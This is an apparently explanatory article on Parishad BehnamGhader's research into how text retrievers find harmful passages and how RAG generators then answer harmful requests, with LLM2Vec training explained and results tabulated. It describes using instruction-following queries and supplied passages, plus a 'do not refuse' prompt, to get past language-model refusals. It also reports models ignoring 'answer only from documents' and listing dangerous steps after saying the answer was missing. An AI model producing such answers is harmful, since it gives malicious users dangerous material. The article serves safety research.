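# Parishad BehnamGhader on how retrievers can be used to find harmful information

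## BehnamGhader's research and how a language model becomes a retriever

BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) found in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* that leading text retrievers, which search a collection for passages matching a query, return relevant harmful passages for many harmful requests. They also found that language models trained to decline such requests often answer them when given the retrieved passages.

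Parishad BehnamGhader, the first author, is a PhD student at McGill University and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. According to her website, she earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering and a master's in artificial intelligence at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, where she wrote her master's thesis on word embeddings. In January 2022 she joined McGill and Mila to work under Siva Reddy, who has co-authored most of her papers since, and in January 2024 she moved from the master's programme to the PhD. She spent the summer of 2024 as a research intern at Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute. ServiceNow AI Research, part of a business-software company, lists her as a visiting researcher.

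Most of her work concerns text retrieval and the language models that read retrieved text. In papers from 2023 and 2024, she and her co-authors examined how well these models use the passages they are given. She then worked on retrievers themselves, with Vaibhav Adlakha as joint first author. In *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024), they converted language models that write text into models that compare texts, and in *LLM2Vec-Gen* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026), they tried to carry a language model's refusals over into its embeddings. In *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics*, Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2026) looked for where systems fail when they use retrieved knowledge to answer questions about photographs. She was the second of seven authors. The latest paper in Mila's list of her publications, *AgentHorizon*, is further from retrieval. In it, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues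 (2026) tested how well language models judge whether a long recorded task on a computer fulfils its instruction. She is the fifth of ten authors and did that work while at ServiceNow.

### Embeddings, ranking and retrieval-augmented generation

The retrievers in the 2025 paper turn each text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026), Google's report on a small embedding model, describes this as placing similar data near each other in a shared space. An embedding has 768 numbers in BERT, a 2018 language model that many older retrievers are based on, and 4,096 in Mistral-7B, one of the models that BehnamGhader and Adlakha converted. The operator of a search system embeds every passage in the collection once, in advance, and stores the results. When a query arrives,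 the system embeds it too, compares it with the stored embeddings, and returns the k most similar passages.

The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For unit vectors, those of length 1, the denominator is 1 and the score is simply a · b. Take embeddings of only two numbers and a query at (0.8, 0.6):

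- A passage at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.
- A passage at (1, 0) scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8.
- A passage at (0, 1) scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

With k = 2, the retriever returns the passages that score 0.96 and 0.8. If the operator deletes the best passage, it returns the other two, which score 0.8 and 0.6. The retriever always returns its k best matches, however poor they are and whatever the query asks for, because it only ranks passages and has no built-in way to reject a query. An operator can add a cut-off that discards every passage scoring below 0.7, for example, but this won't filter out a passage that answers a harmful query well, because that passage is a good match.

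An instruction-following retriever also follows instructions in the query about which passages count as relevant. A user might ask for only bread recipes without yeast. When BehnamGhader and colleagues tested LLM2Vec, they put a short instruction before each query. For one dataset, the instruction was "Given a claim, find documents that refute the claim"; for another, it asked for documents that support or refute the claim. The instruction changes the query's embedding, and therefore the ranking, without changing the stored passages. A user with a harmful aim can use the same mechanism to narrow a search to passages that fit particular circumstances.

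Sometimes the user reads the retriever's results directly. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system instead gives the results and the user's question to a language model, the generator, which uses them to write an answer. A harmful request to a RAG system therefore passes through two models, but only the generator can refuse it, because the retriever outputs a ranking rather than text. BehnamGhader and colleagues studied both direct retrieval and RAG.

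### Why a model that writes text makes a poor encoder

Four of the six retrievers in the 2025 paper started out as large language models of the decoder-only type, the type behind most chatbots. Such a model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and predicts each from the tokens before it. Inside the model, every token has a representation, a list of numbers that each layer updates by a step called attention. In simplified form, the update for the token at position i is

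oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the information that the token at position j has to offer and wᵢⱼ is the weight the model calculates for it. In a decoder-only model the sum covers only positions up to i. This is causal attention: nothing that comes later in the text can affect the representation of an earlier token.

Causal attention suits writing because the later tokens do not exist yet. An encoder, a model that produces embeddings, has the whole text available, so the restriction loses information. BehnamGhader and colleagues showed this with 35 sets of sentences that begin alike and end differently. In one sentence, a woman loves to travel in summer, especially to cold places; in another with the same opening, she prefers hot, bustling tourist spots. Under causal attention, the words of the shared opening have exactly the same representations in both sentences, so averaging over those words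 gives the same result for both.

The representation of a text's last token can draw on everything before it, and many earlier systems used it as the embedding of the whole text. That worked badly here without further training. On a sample of 15 embedding tasks, Mistral-7B scored 22.12 with the last token and 43.00 with the average over all tokens, even though the representations of early tokens contain no information about the text that follows them.

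BehnamGhader and colleagues still thought decoder-only models worth converting. In their original training these models learn from every token, whereas BERT-like encoders learn only from the 15 per cent or so that the trainers hide. They are also good at following instructions, which a general-purpose embedding model needs to do. However, they are larger and so run more slowly, and embeddings of 4,096 numbers take over five times the storage of BERT's 768.

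### The three steps of LLM2Vec

**Bidirectional attention.** The first step removes the restriction. In the formula above, the sum now runs over all positions, so each token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before. Nothing else in the model changes. This step alone makes most models worse, because they were not trained to use information from later tokens. BehnamGhader and colleagues measured the effect on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which then averaged scores from 56 English datasets covering retrieval, clustering, classification and four other kinds of task. Llama-3-8B fell from 43.98 to 30.56, but Mistral-7B rose from 42.46 to 46.86. Mistral-7B's internal representations hardly changed when the restriction was removed, and the researchers suspect that its makers used some form of bidirectional attention in part of its original training.

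The second step, **masked next-token prediction**, teaches the model to use its new access to later tokens. The trainers replace some of the tokens in a text with underscores and train the model to predict them from the context on both sides. The prediction for a hidden token at position i comes from the representation at position i−1, not from the hidden position itself. In "The cat _ on the mat", the model must predict "sat", at position 3, from the representation of "cat", at position 2. Decoder-only models already use each position to predict the next token, so this step stays close to the original training, but the representation of "cat" can now include information from "on the mat".

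This training took only 1,000 steps on text from Wikipedia, or about 100 minutes on a single graphics processor for the 7B and 8B models ("B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model). The trainers used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They chose Wikipedia because the models had presumably already read it, so any improvement would come from the new form of attention and not from new knowledge. In one test, a simple classifier had to divide sentences into phrases. Removing the restriction of causal attention lowered the score of the smallest model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, from 86.10 to 76.50, and masked next-token prediction then raised it to 90.51.

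**Unsupervised contrastive learning.** The model now represents single tokens well, but it has not been trained to represent whole texts. To get one embedding per text, BehnamGhader and colleagues average the representations of its tokens, excluding the instruction tokens, which can still affect the average through attention. They then train the model with contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart.

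Matching pairs normally have to come from somewhere. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, found a way to do without them: pair each sentence with itself. The model processes the sentence twice with dropout switched on, a standard training device that sets a random selection of internal values to zero. Because the selection differs between the two passes, the two embeddings differ slightly, and they serve as the matching pair. The other sentences in the same batch serve as the texts to push away. For sentence i the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

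ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- hᵢ is the embedding of sentence i from the first pass, and hᵢ⁺ its embedding from the second.
- hⱼ⁺ is the second-pass embedding of sentence j. The sum runs over all N sentences in the batch, from j = 1 to N, and so includes sentence i itself.
- sim is cosine similarity, exp is the exponential function and log the natural logarithm.
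- τ, the temperature, is a positive number fixed before training. The smaller it is, the more a given difference in similarity counts.

The fraction lies between 0 and 1. When a sentence's embedding is much closer to its own second embedding than to other sentences' embeddings, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0. The vectors from the ranking example show this for a batch of two sentences with τ = 0.1. Suppose hᵢ is (0.8, 0.6) and its partner is (0.6, 0.8), so their similarity is 0.96. If the other sentence is at (1, 0), its similarity to hᵢ is 0.8 and the loss is about 0.18. If it is at (0, 1), the similarity is 0.6 and the loss drops to about 0.03.

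The small random difference between the passes is essential. On a standard test of sentence similarity, Gao and colleagues' BERT model scored 82.5 with ordinary dropout and 71.1 with none. It scored 43.6 when they kept dropout but set the same values to zero in both passes. For the larger models in LLM2Vec, BehnamGhader and colleagues increased the share of values set to zero from the usual 10 per cent to 30. This stage took another 1,000 training steps, or three hours for the 7B and 8B models, and raised Mistral-7B's MTEB score from 49.43 to 56.80, the best result at the time for any model trained without labelled data.

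### Supervised training on queries and passages

The three steps use no examples of queries paired with answers, but an optional further stage does. In this stage, BehnamGhader and colleagues applied contrastive learning again, using a public collection of about 1.5 million examples, most of them questions or search queries with passages that answer them. Now hᵢ is the embedding of a query and hᵢ⁺ is the embedding of its correct passage. The loss also pushes the query's embedding away from those of hard negatives, which are passages that resemble a correct answer but aren't one. In the formula that Gao and colleagues give for this case, the denominator gains a second term for each example in the batch, exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ), where hⱼ⁻ is the embedding of a hard negative.

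The collection draws on well-known datasets of web searches, encyclopedia questions, fact-checking claims and duplicate forum questions. None of them is a collection of harmful requests. The loss is lower when the passage that matches the query scores high and the rest score low, and it has no term for harm. Any skill the trained retriever has at finding harmful passages is therefore its general skill at finding relevant ones, applied to a harmful query.

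The retriever that BehnamGhader and colleagues tested in their 2025 paper comes from this supervised stage. It is based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. McGill-NLP's *LLM2Vec* collection, which holds the released models, has separate versions for the different stages of training. This one is labeled "mntp-supervised", meaning that it was trained with masked next-token prediction and then supervised training, without the SimCSE step. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had been through safety training, which shapes what a model writes, but the converted model no longer writes text.

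### Benchmark results of 2024 and later models

The 2024 paper covers four models between 1.3B and 8B parameters. These are their MTEB averages over 56 datasets:

| Starting model | Causal attention, no training | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 1 to 3 | Supervised training only, causal attention | Steps 1 and 2, then supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 35.05 | 41.43 | 49.42 | 60.44 | 61.85 |
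| Llama-2-7B | 44.54 | 45.70 | 55.36 | 62.96 | 64.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.46 | 49.43 | 56.80 | 63.20 | 64.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.98 | 48.84 | 56.23 | 63.87 | 65.01 |

The steps matter most when there are no labelled examples. After supervised training, the converted and unconverted versions of each model score within two points of each other, although the converted one reaches a given score in fewer training steps. The pattern is clearer on the 15 retrieval datasets within MTEB, where Llama-3-8B scores 15.17 untrained and 39.19 after all three steps. Supervised training raises its score to 55.42 if the model keeps causal attention, and to 56.63 if the first two steps are applied beforehand. Most of this model's retrieval ability therefore comes from the examples of queries and passages.

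In March 2024 the supervised Mistral version ranked sixth on the public MTEB leaderboard, and first among models trained only on public data. The top model, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, scored 67.56.

MTEB's English benchmark has changed, and averages from its two versions are not comparable. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes the second version as a set of 41 datasets that tests more realistically how models handle new material. On this version, BehnamGhader and colleagues report a score of 65.7 for a supervised LLM2Vec model of the 8B class. Google's first EmbeddingGemma, from 2025, scores 69.67 with 308 million parameters. EmbeddingGemma 2, from October 2026, scores 68.46 with the 271 million it uses for text, about a thirtieth of the LLM2Vec model's size. LLM2Vec is no longer among the top-scoring models, but this comparison is weak evidence about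 its recipe alone. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 on some 2.9 trillion tokens of text, images, sound and video, and for much of that training it learned to imitate the embeddings of a larger Google model.

Like LLM2Vec, EmbeddingGemma 2 begins as a decoder-only model, switches to bidirectional attention, averages over tokens and finishes with contrastive learning on matching pairs. Its developers leave out a separate stage like masked next-token prediction, which they consider costly and unnecessary, but say their first round of training on text may prepare the model for bidirectional attention, much as that stage did in LLM2Vec. Large retrievers are still used alongside small ones. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) compares models including Qwen3-Emb-8B and Llama-Nemotron-Embed-8B, both of LLM2Vec's size, and NV-Embed-v2, one of the six retrievers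 that BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy tested with harmful requests.

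## What retrievers return when asked for harmful material

Most earlier research on retriever safety concerned corpus poisoning, in which an attacker plants passages in the collection that a retriever searches so that people who ask harmless questions get false answers. BehnamGhader and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the name of Apple's chief executive. The user is the victim in such an attack, and the attacker must be able to add text to the collection.

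In their own study, the user has the harmful aim. The collection already contains harmful material, nobody has tampered with it, and the retriever works as its developers intended, so a check for planted passages would find nothing wrong. This risk has had less attention. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) report in *RAG-Safety-Bench* that most research on the safety and security of RAG systems still deals with attacks on the collection, which plant malicious text or extract private data.

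### The design of AdvBench-IR

To measure how well retrievers answer harmful requests, BehnamGhader and colleagues needed both the requests and passages that answer them. They took the requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions from a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues on attacks against safety-trained language models, and sorted them into five categories: illegal activities (36.3 per cent), cybercrime (31.7), misinformation (13.3), harassment (12.5), and chemical and biological weapons and drugs (6.2).

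Real harmful passages are difficult to collect, so the researchers had a language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write one document for each request. They told it to produce a titled, encyclopedia-style article in at most four steps, and they checked the results with Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The documents average about 295 tokens. The researchers split them into chunks of at most 100 tokens, which gave 1,796 passages, or about three and a half per request. They mixed these with passages from a December 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia, which served as the harmless material. Their research group, McGill NLP, has put the harmful queries and passages online as a dataset called AdvBench-IR.

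The main measure is top-k accuracy. A result counts as correct if it comes from the document written for the request, so top-1 accuracy is the share of requests for which the first result is correct.

BehnamGhader and colleagues do not discuss some features of this design that affect what the scores mean. Llama Guard judges whether a text is harmful, not whether its instructions would work, so a high score means that the retriever found text on the requested subject, but not necessarily text that a reader could use. A chunk of a harmful document may also be harmless by itself. For example, one of the two sample documents on McGill NLP's project page answers a request for false information about a disease but ends by sending readers to official health agencies. A retriever that returned only this ending would still score a hit.

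The third feature works in the opposite direction, because Wikipedia contains some harmful information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a language model search Wikipedia articles for answers to potentially harmful questions, and collected 987 such questions, 304 of them about explosives. If a retriever returns a harmful Wikipedia passage for an AdvBench request, the scoring counts it as a miss.

### Results for six retrievers

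Four of the six retrievers, LLM2Vec, NV-Embed, Promptriever and BGE-en-icl, are based on large language models. The other two are DPR, from 2020, and Contriever, from 2022. For comparison, BehnamGhader and colleagues also tested the retrievers on ordinary questions from Natural Questions, a dataset whose answers can be found in Wikipedia. All figures are percentages.

| Retriever | AdvBench-IR, top-1 | AdvBench-IR, top-5 | Natural Questions, top-1 | First result is any harmful passage |
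|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96 | 34.42 | 44.52 | 43.08 |
| Contriever | 50.19 | 71.92 | 40.58 | 90.77 |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35 | 81.92 | 50.91 | 99.04 |
| NV-Embed | 59.04 | 78.46 | 59.61 | 97.50 |
| Promptriever | 49.23 | 78.08 | 50.22 | 99.42 |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69 | 78.46 | 62.66 | 93.85 |

LLM2Vec put a correct passage first for 319 of the 520 requests (61.35 per cent). It put one in the first five results for 426 requests and in the first hundred for 511.

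The last column counts a harmful passage even if it was written for a different request. By this measure, LLM2Vec's first result was harmful for 515 requests, including 196 where the passage belonged to another request. The top-1 score counts those 196 as misses, so it can understate how much relevant harmful material a user gets. For example, 24 of the requests concern bombs, and a passage written for one of them may well answer another.

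Scores also differ between harm categories. LLM2Vec's top-1 accuracy is 50 per cent for chemical and biological weapons and drugs and 71 per cent for harassment. BGE-en-icl has a wider spread, from 25 per cent for weapons and drugs to 61 per cent for cybercrime. But the weapons and drugs category has only 32 requests, so BGE-en-icl's 25 per cent is 8 requests. It finds a correct passage within its first five results for 25 of the 32.

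Misinformation has the lowest top-5 score for four of the six retrievers. This is probably partly because some of these requests ask for a new text, such as a fake news article, without naming a subject, so the matching document has little in common with the request. Such requests are also an odd test of search, since the user is asking the system to write a text rather than find one. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left requests to generate harmful content out of their benchmark because the benchmark is about answering questions.

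### Harmful and ordinary retrieval improve together

BehnamGhader and colleagues report that a retriever's performance on harmful requests correlates strongly with its performance on ordinary questions, and that all four retrievers based on large language models beat DPR and Contriever on both. This is true of top-5 accuracy, but at top-1 Contriever is slightly ahead of Promptriever on AdvBench-IR, with 261 requests against 256.

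The published figures suggest a weaker relationship between accuracy on AdvBench-IR and Natural Questions than the word "strongly" implies. Across the six retrievers, the correlation is about 0.48 for top-1 accuracy and 0.68 for top-5, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. Without DPR, the top-1 figure falls to about 0.35. BGE-en-icl ranks first on Natural Questions but third on AdvBench-IR, while LLM2Vec ranks third on Natural Questions and first on AdvBench-IR. Six models that differ in size, starting point and training data are not enough to establish how strong the relationship is.

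Better evidence comes from the 2026 paper on LLM2Vec-Gen, in which BehnamGhader and colleagues applied the unsupervised LLM2Vec recipe to four sizes of the same model family, Qwen-3. Here the score on AdvBench-IR is top-5 accuracy, and the score for ordinary retrieval is the average on MTEB's retrieval tasks:

| Model size | AdvBench-IR | Ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| 4B | 50.8 | 41.1 |
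| 8B | 54.2 | 42.7 |

The smallest model, with 0.6B parameters, scored 31.5 on AdvBench-IR. Since the recipe stays the same, the rise in both columns is probably due to the larger models' greater general ability. These scores are not comparable with those of the six retrievers above, because these models had no supervised training and the 2026 paper describes the collection differently, counting the Wikipedia passages among the 1,796.

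Larger models tend to be better at both ordinary and harmful retrieval, but the way they are trained can weaken the link between the two. In *ULME*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3 models to produce embeddings and write answers at the same time. Their AdvBench-IR scores also rise with size, from 34.9 at 1.7B to 43.2 at 8B. But at each of the three sizes in the table, their model is better than LLM2Vec at ordinary retrieval and returns fewer harmful passages. At 8B it scores 52.3 on ordinary retrieval, almost ten points higher than LLM2Vec, while its AdvBench-IR score is 11 points lower.

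BehnamGhader and colleagues expect retrievers to become better at searching the large amount of harmful content on the internet, so the risk would grow even if nobody set out to build a harmful tool. They call for retrievers that cannot carry out malicious requests but remain good at benign ones.

### Safety training carries over poorly

Promptriever and LLM2Vec were both built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is safety-trained. They returned harmful passages about as often as NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl, whose starting models BehnamGhader and colleagues do not count as safety-trained. At top-1, Promptriever and LLM2Vec averaged 55.3 per cent, against 55.9 per cent for the other two. At top-5 they were slightly less safe, averaging 80.0 per cent against 78.5. The researchers conclude that safety training transfers poorly to retrieval.

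That conclusion fits the figures, but the comparison is not controlled, because the four retrievers differ in much more than the safety training of their starting models. A cleaner test would build retrievers with the same recipe from two versions of one language model, one from before safety training and one from after. BehnamGhader and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results can't rule out a small effect.

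In their 2026 paper, BehnamGhader and colleagues attribute this to contrastive learning. They say it moves texts into a new embedding space, keeping the subject of a query but discarding information about what the model would have answered, which for a harmful query may be a refusal.

### Detailed queries for particular passages

To test whether instruction-following helps someone with a harmful aim, BehnamGhader and colleagues chose 50 varied requests from AdvBench and had Mistral-7B-Instruct write ten passages answering each one in different ways, for instance with different tools or materials. A language model then wrote a detailed query for each passage, meant to single it out from the others. The researchers added the 500 passages to the collection and ran the queries through Promptriever.

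For each of the 50 requests, BehnamGhader and colleagues recorded how Promptriever ranked all ten passages for each of the ten detailed queries, then averaged the ranks over the requests. Ranks run from 0, the most similar, to 100. The passage that a query was written for had an average rank of 2.09, which means that about two other passages came before it. In the full ten-by-ten grid of results, the averages range from 1.2 to 3.5 for the matching passages and from 5.8 to 17 for the rest, whose mean is about 10.6. If the added details had made no difference, the matching passages would have ranked about the same as the others.

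Promptriever can therefore tell apart passages that all answer the same general request. The researchers describe this as exploiting its ability to follow instructions, but their experiment does not isolate that ability. They tested only Promptriever and did not compare it with a retriever that does not follow instructions. Each detailed query was also derived from its passage and shares much of its content, so a retriever that only matched content might also rank the right passage near the top.

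In a search for bread recipes without yeast, a recipe that mentions yeast several times has much in common with the query but fails its condition, so only a retriever that takes account of the condition will rank it low. A test built on exclusions like this, with Contriever as a comparison, would show how much instruction-following adds. The paper's test is also easier than a real search in one respect, because the language model that wrote the queries was given the passages, while a real user has to guess what the collection contains. BehnamGhader and colleagues raise none of these objections.

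A retriever does not need to follow instructions to find harmful material for simple requests. Contriever, which does not follow instructions, returns a correct passage first for half of the AdvBench requests. The paper's basic finding applies to a much broader class of retrievers than the instruction-following ones named in its title.

### The effect of machine-written passages

BehnamGhader and colleagues name two limitations of their study. One is that a language model wrote all their harmful passages, and retrievers may be biased towards such text. This bias could affect every query in AdvBench-IR, because the Wikipedia passages are not machine-written.

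Two studies from 2026 have since examined this bias. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) mixed human-written passages with versions that a language model had reworded without changing the meaning, then scored how well retrievers ranked the relevant passages of each kind. Before supervised training, Contriever ranked the human versions higher, by 27.7 to 22.7 on a set of scientific claims. After training on MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches with relevant passages, it ranked the machine versions higher, by 31.0 to 24.0. BehnamGhader and colleagues used a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, so their concern is justified for that retriever.

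It is less clear for the other retrievers. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Retrievers trained mainly on examples of relevant passages almost always preferred machine-written text, but general-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. The researchers trace the preference to the training examples, in which passages marked as relevant tend to have more predictable wording than other passages. A retriever can therefore learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance, and machine-written text also tends to have predictable wording. The 13 retrievers did not include any of the four based on large language models in the 2025 paper.

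The bias can explain only part of the AdvBench-IR results. It may help harmful passages outrank Wikipedia passages, which would raise the share of queries whose first result is harmful. It helps a retriever much less in choosing the correct passage from the 1,796 harmful ones, because the same model wrote them all. LLM2Vec's 319 correct first results are therefore stronger evidence of skill than its 515 harmful first results.

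A related problem, which BehnamGhader and colleagues do not mention, is that nearly all the harmful documents are step-by-step articles. Many AdvBench requests are for instructions, and Wikipedia articles are rarely written that way, so a retriever could often separate harmful documents from Wikipedia articles by the type of text alone. Real harmful material is more varied. It includes forum posts, news reports and warnings, and much of it is only partly relevant.

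### How much retrievers add to ordinary web search

The study measures what retrievers can find in a prepared collection. It does not test whether they help a person find more than an ordinary search engine would, or how much more, and the paper does not list this among its limitations. The comparison matters because a tool that returns only what anyone can already find adds little danger.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, provide some evidence from real web pages. They had a language model write search queries for 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, another test set. Their system sent the queries to Google, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and revised them for up to ten rounds. GPT-4 rated each page on its relevance and, on a five-level scale, on how far it opposed or enabled the behaviour. The researchers wanted one relevant page per level for each behaviour,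 1,600 in all, and found 1,405. The search therefore found a page at the highest level, which is for pages that directly enable the behaviour, for at least 125 behaviours, even if all 195 missing pages were at that level.

This supports the assumption behind AdvBench-IR that harmful material exists for a retriever to find. It also suggests that a persistent user can already reach some of it through public search engines, although ten rounds of automated searching take more effort than one query to a retriever. To measure the added risk, researchers would have to give the search engine and the retriever the same requests and compare the time and effort needed to get a usable answer.

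Retrievers may help malicious users more with material that public search engines do not cover. The published version of the paper, from July 2025, mentions collections of leaked messages, which a malicious user could search for home addresses or other personal details. Anyone with a copy of such a collection could run a freely available retriever on it. BehnamGhader and colleagues did not test this, and the second limitation they list is that they ran no experiments on sensitive or personal information.

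## What a language model does with the retrieved passages

A generator can repeat the passages it receives, combine them with what it learned in training, ignore them, or refuse to answer. BehnamGhader's earlier studies tested this with ordinary questions.

### Two earlier studies of ordinary questions

BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022), in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, examined whether the retriever or the language model was to blame for wrong answers. Their main test used science questions that require combining several statements. Each question came with up to 25 statements, some necessary and some distracting. The best retriever, Contriever, was only 47 per cent accurate, even though the researchers had set it to pick the correct number of statements. On 340 questions, Contriever missed at least one necessary statement in nearly 85 per cent of cases, and the language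 model Flan-T5 answered 19 per cent of those correctly. Even when Contriever missed nothing, Flan-T5 answered only 34 per cent correctly, though the researchers blamed the retriever more. They also read 50 answers that Flan-T5 wrote after receiving one statement that was enough to answer the question, and found that 18 per cent had no basis in the statement.

In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues judged answers on whether they were correct and whether the supplied passages supported them. Exact match, a traditional measure of correctness, accepts only an answer identical to the reference. If the reference is "London, England", a full sentence saying that One Direction are from London, England scores zero. Human judges accepted 961 of 1,200 answers from four models, but exact match accepted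 only 22 per cent of those 961. The researchers preferred recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, which averaged 0.85 on the same answers. They also told the models to reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer. On Natural Questions, Llama-2 did so for 97.8 per cent of irrelevant passages, but also for 57.8 per cent of passages that contained the answer.

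The models in both studies are long out of date, so the figures are of historical interest, but they still show that the passages only partly determine the answer. A harmful answer may contain material that is in none of the passages, and a model may decline a harmful request because it failed to find the answer in them.

### The 2025 experiment with harmful passages

In the RAG part of their 2025 paper, BehnamGhader and colleagues used the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B as generators. For each AdvBench request, NV-Embed chose up to ten passages from the mixture of harmful passages and Wikipedia, and Llama Guard judged whether the answers were harmful. All three models gave harmful answers more often with passages than without. With ten passages, Llama Guard flagged 67.12 per cent of Llama-3-8B's answers, or 349 of 520. The text does not give the rate without passages,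 so it does not show the size of the increase.

The prompt included an instruction not to refuse, so the 67.12 per cent figure does not reflect ordinary use. That instruction probably contributed to the models' compliance, along with the passages. The paper does not state whether the runs without passages used the same instructions. The set-up is realistic for someone who runs an open model on their own computer and can write any prompt. It is less representative of a commercial chatbot, whose operator adds instructions the user does not control.

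The result for Mistral-7B is little evidence about safety training, because the researchers call that model unaligned. The experiment also can't isolate which feature of the passages caused the increase. Most of the passages were harmful, so the increase could come from the answers they contained, their subject, or just the presence of extra text. Later studies tried to separate these causes.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

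In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from the English Wikipedia, a collection most operators would consider harmless. They retrieved the paragraphs with BM25, which matches words rather than embeddings, and told the models to answer only from the documents. They used a version of Llama Guard to classify the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with documents than without. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

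Only 5.3 per cent of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5 per cent of the questions with such a set, and to 7.9 per cent of the rest. Weighting each rate by how often it applies gives the overall figure:

0.053 × 31.5 + 0.947 × 7.9 ≈ 1.7 + 7.5 = 9.2

The safe sets therefore account for about 82 per cent of the model's unsafe answers. An unsafe document is much more likely than a safe one to lead to an unsafe answer, but safe documents are far more common.

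The effect differs greatly between models. These are the percentages of unsafe answers for six of the eleven:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

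Gemma-7B's low rates are misleading because it also refused 22.2 per cent of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. An and colleagues therefore attribute its apparent safety to poor reading of the documents.

The researchers found two ways that safe documents led to unsafe answers. Sometimes the model turned the information to a harmful purpose, such as using a document about how police track vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful material from its own training, despite being told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that models learn in safety training to refuse harmful requests that come without documents, but that this does not carry over to summarising sources. They did not test this explanation directly.

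The researchers counted a document as unsafe only if two language models both judged it unsafe. A Wikipedia paragraph can seem harmless and still contain the fact that a harmful question asks for, so some of the "safe" sets may have supplied part of the answer.

### Answers, related documents and random documents

Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed RAG-Safety-Bench to control for this. They asked each of 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing at least part of the answer, with articles on the same subject that did not answer the question, and with random harmless articles. They supplied the documents directly so that a retriever's mistakes could not affect the results. They also used another language model to check that the related articles did not answer the question.

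The table shows accuracy, the percentage of questions for which the response contained specific content from the reference answer:

| Model | No documents | Answer supplied | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
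| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave an accurate answer to 22 questions without documents, 143 with the answer supplied and one with random documents.

The researchers measured harm separately from accuracy, by a majority vote of three safety classifiers. The harm rates were lower than the accuracy rates. The classifiers did not flag some accurate answers about historical events or non-violent crimes, though the researchers thought many of these deserved a flag. In other accurate answers, the model gave the information but added that it was for educational purposes only. A response can also be harmful but inaccurate if it gives dangerous advice that differs from the reference answer.

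The classifiers often disagreed. On questions about fraud and scams, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2 per cent of responses and WildGuard flagged 16.2 per cent. This is a reason for caution about the exact rates in the 2025 paper and in An and colleagues' study, which both relied on a single classifier to judge answers.

For all five models, the harm rate was highest when the documents contained the answer. With related documents that lacked the answer, the rate was roughly the same as without documents, or lower, for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. It was slightly higher for Phi-4 and clearly higher only for Qwen-2.5-7B. In one case, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given related documents, it wrote that they lacked the answer but still listed steps.

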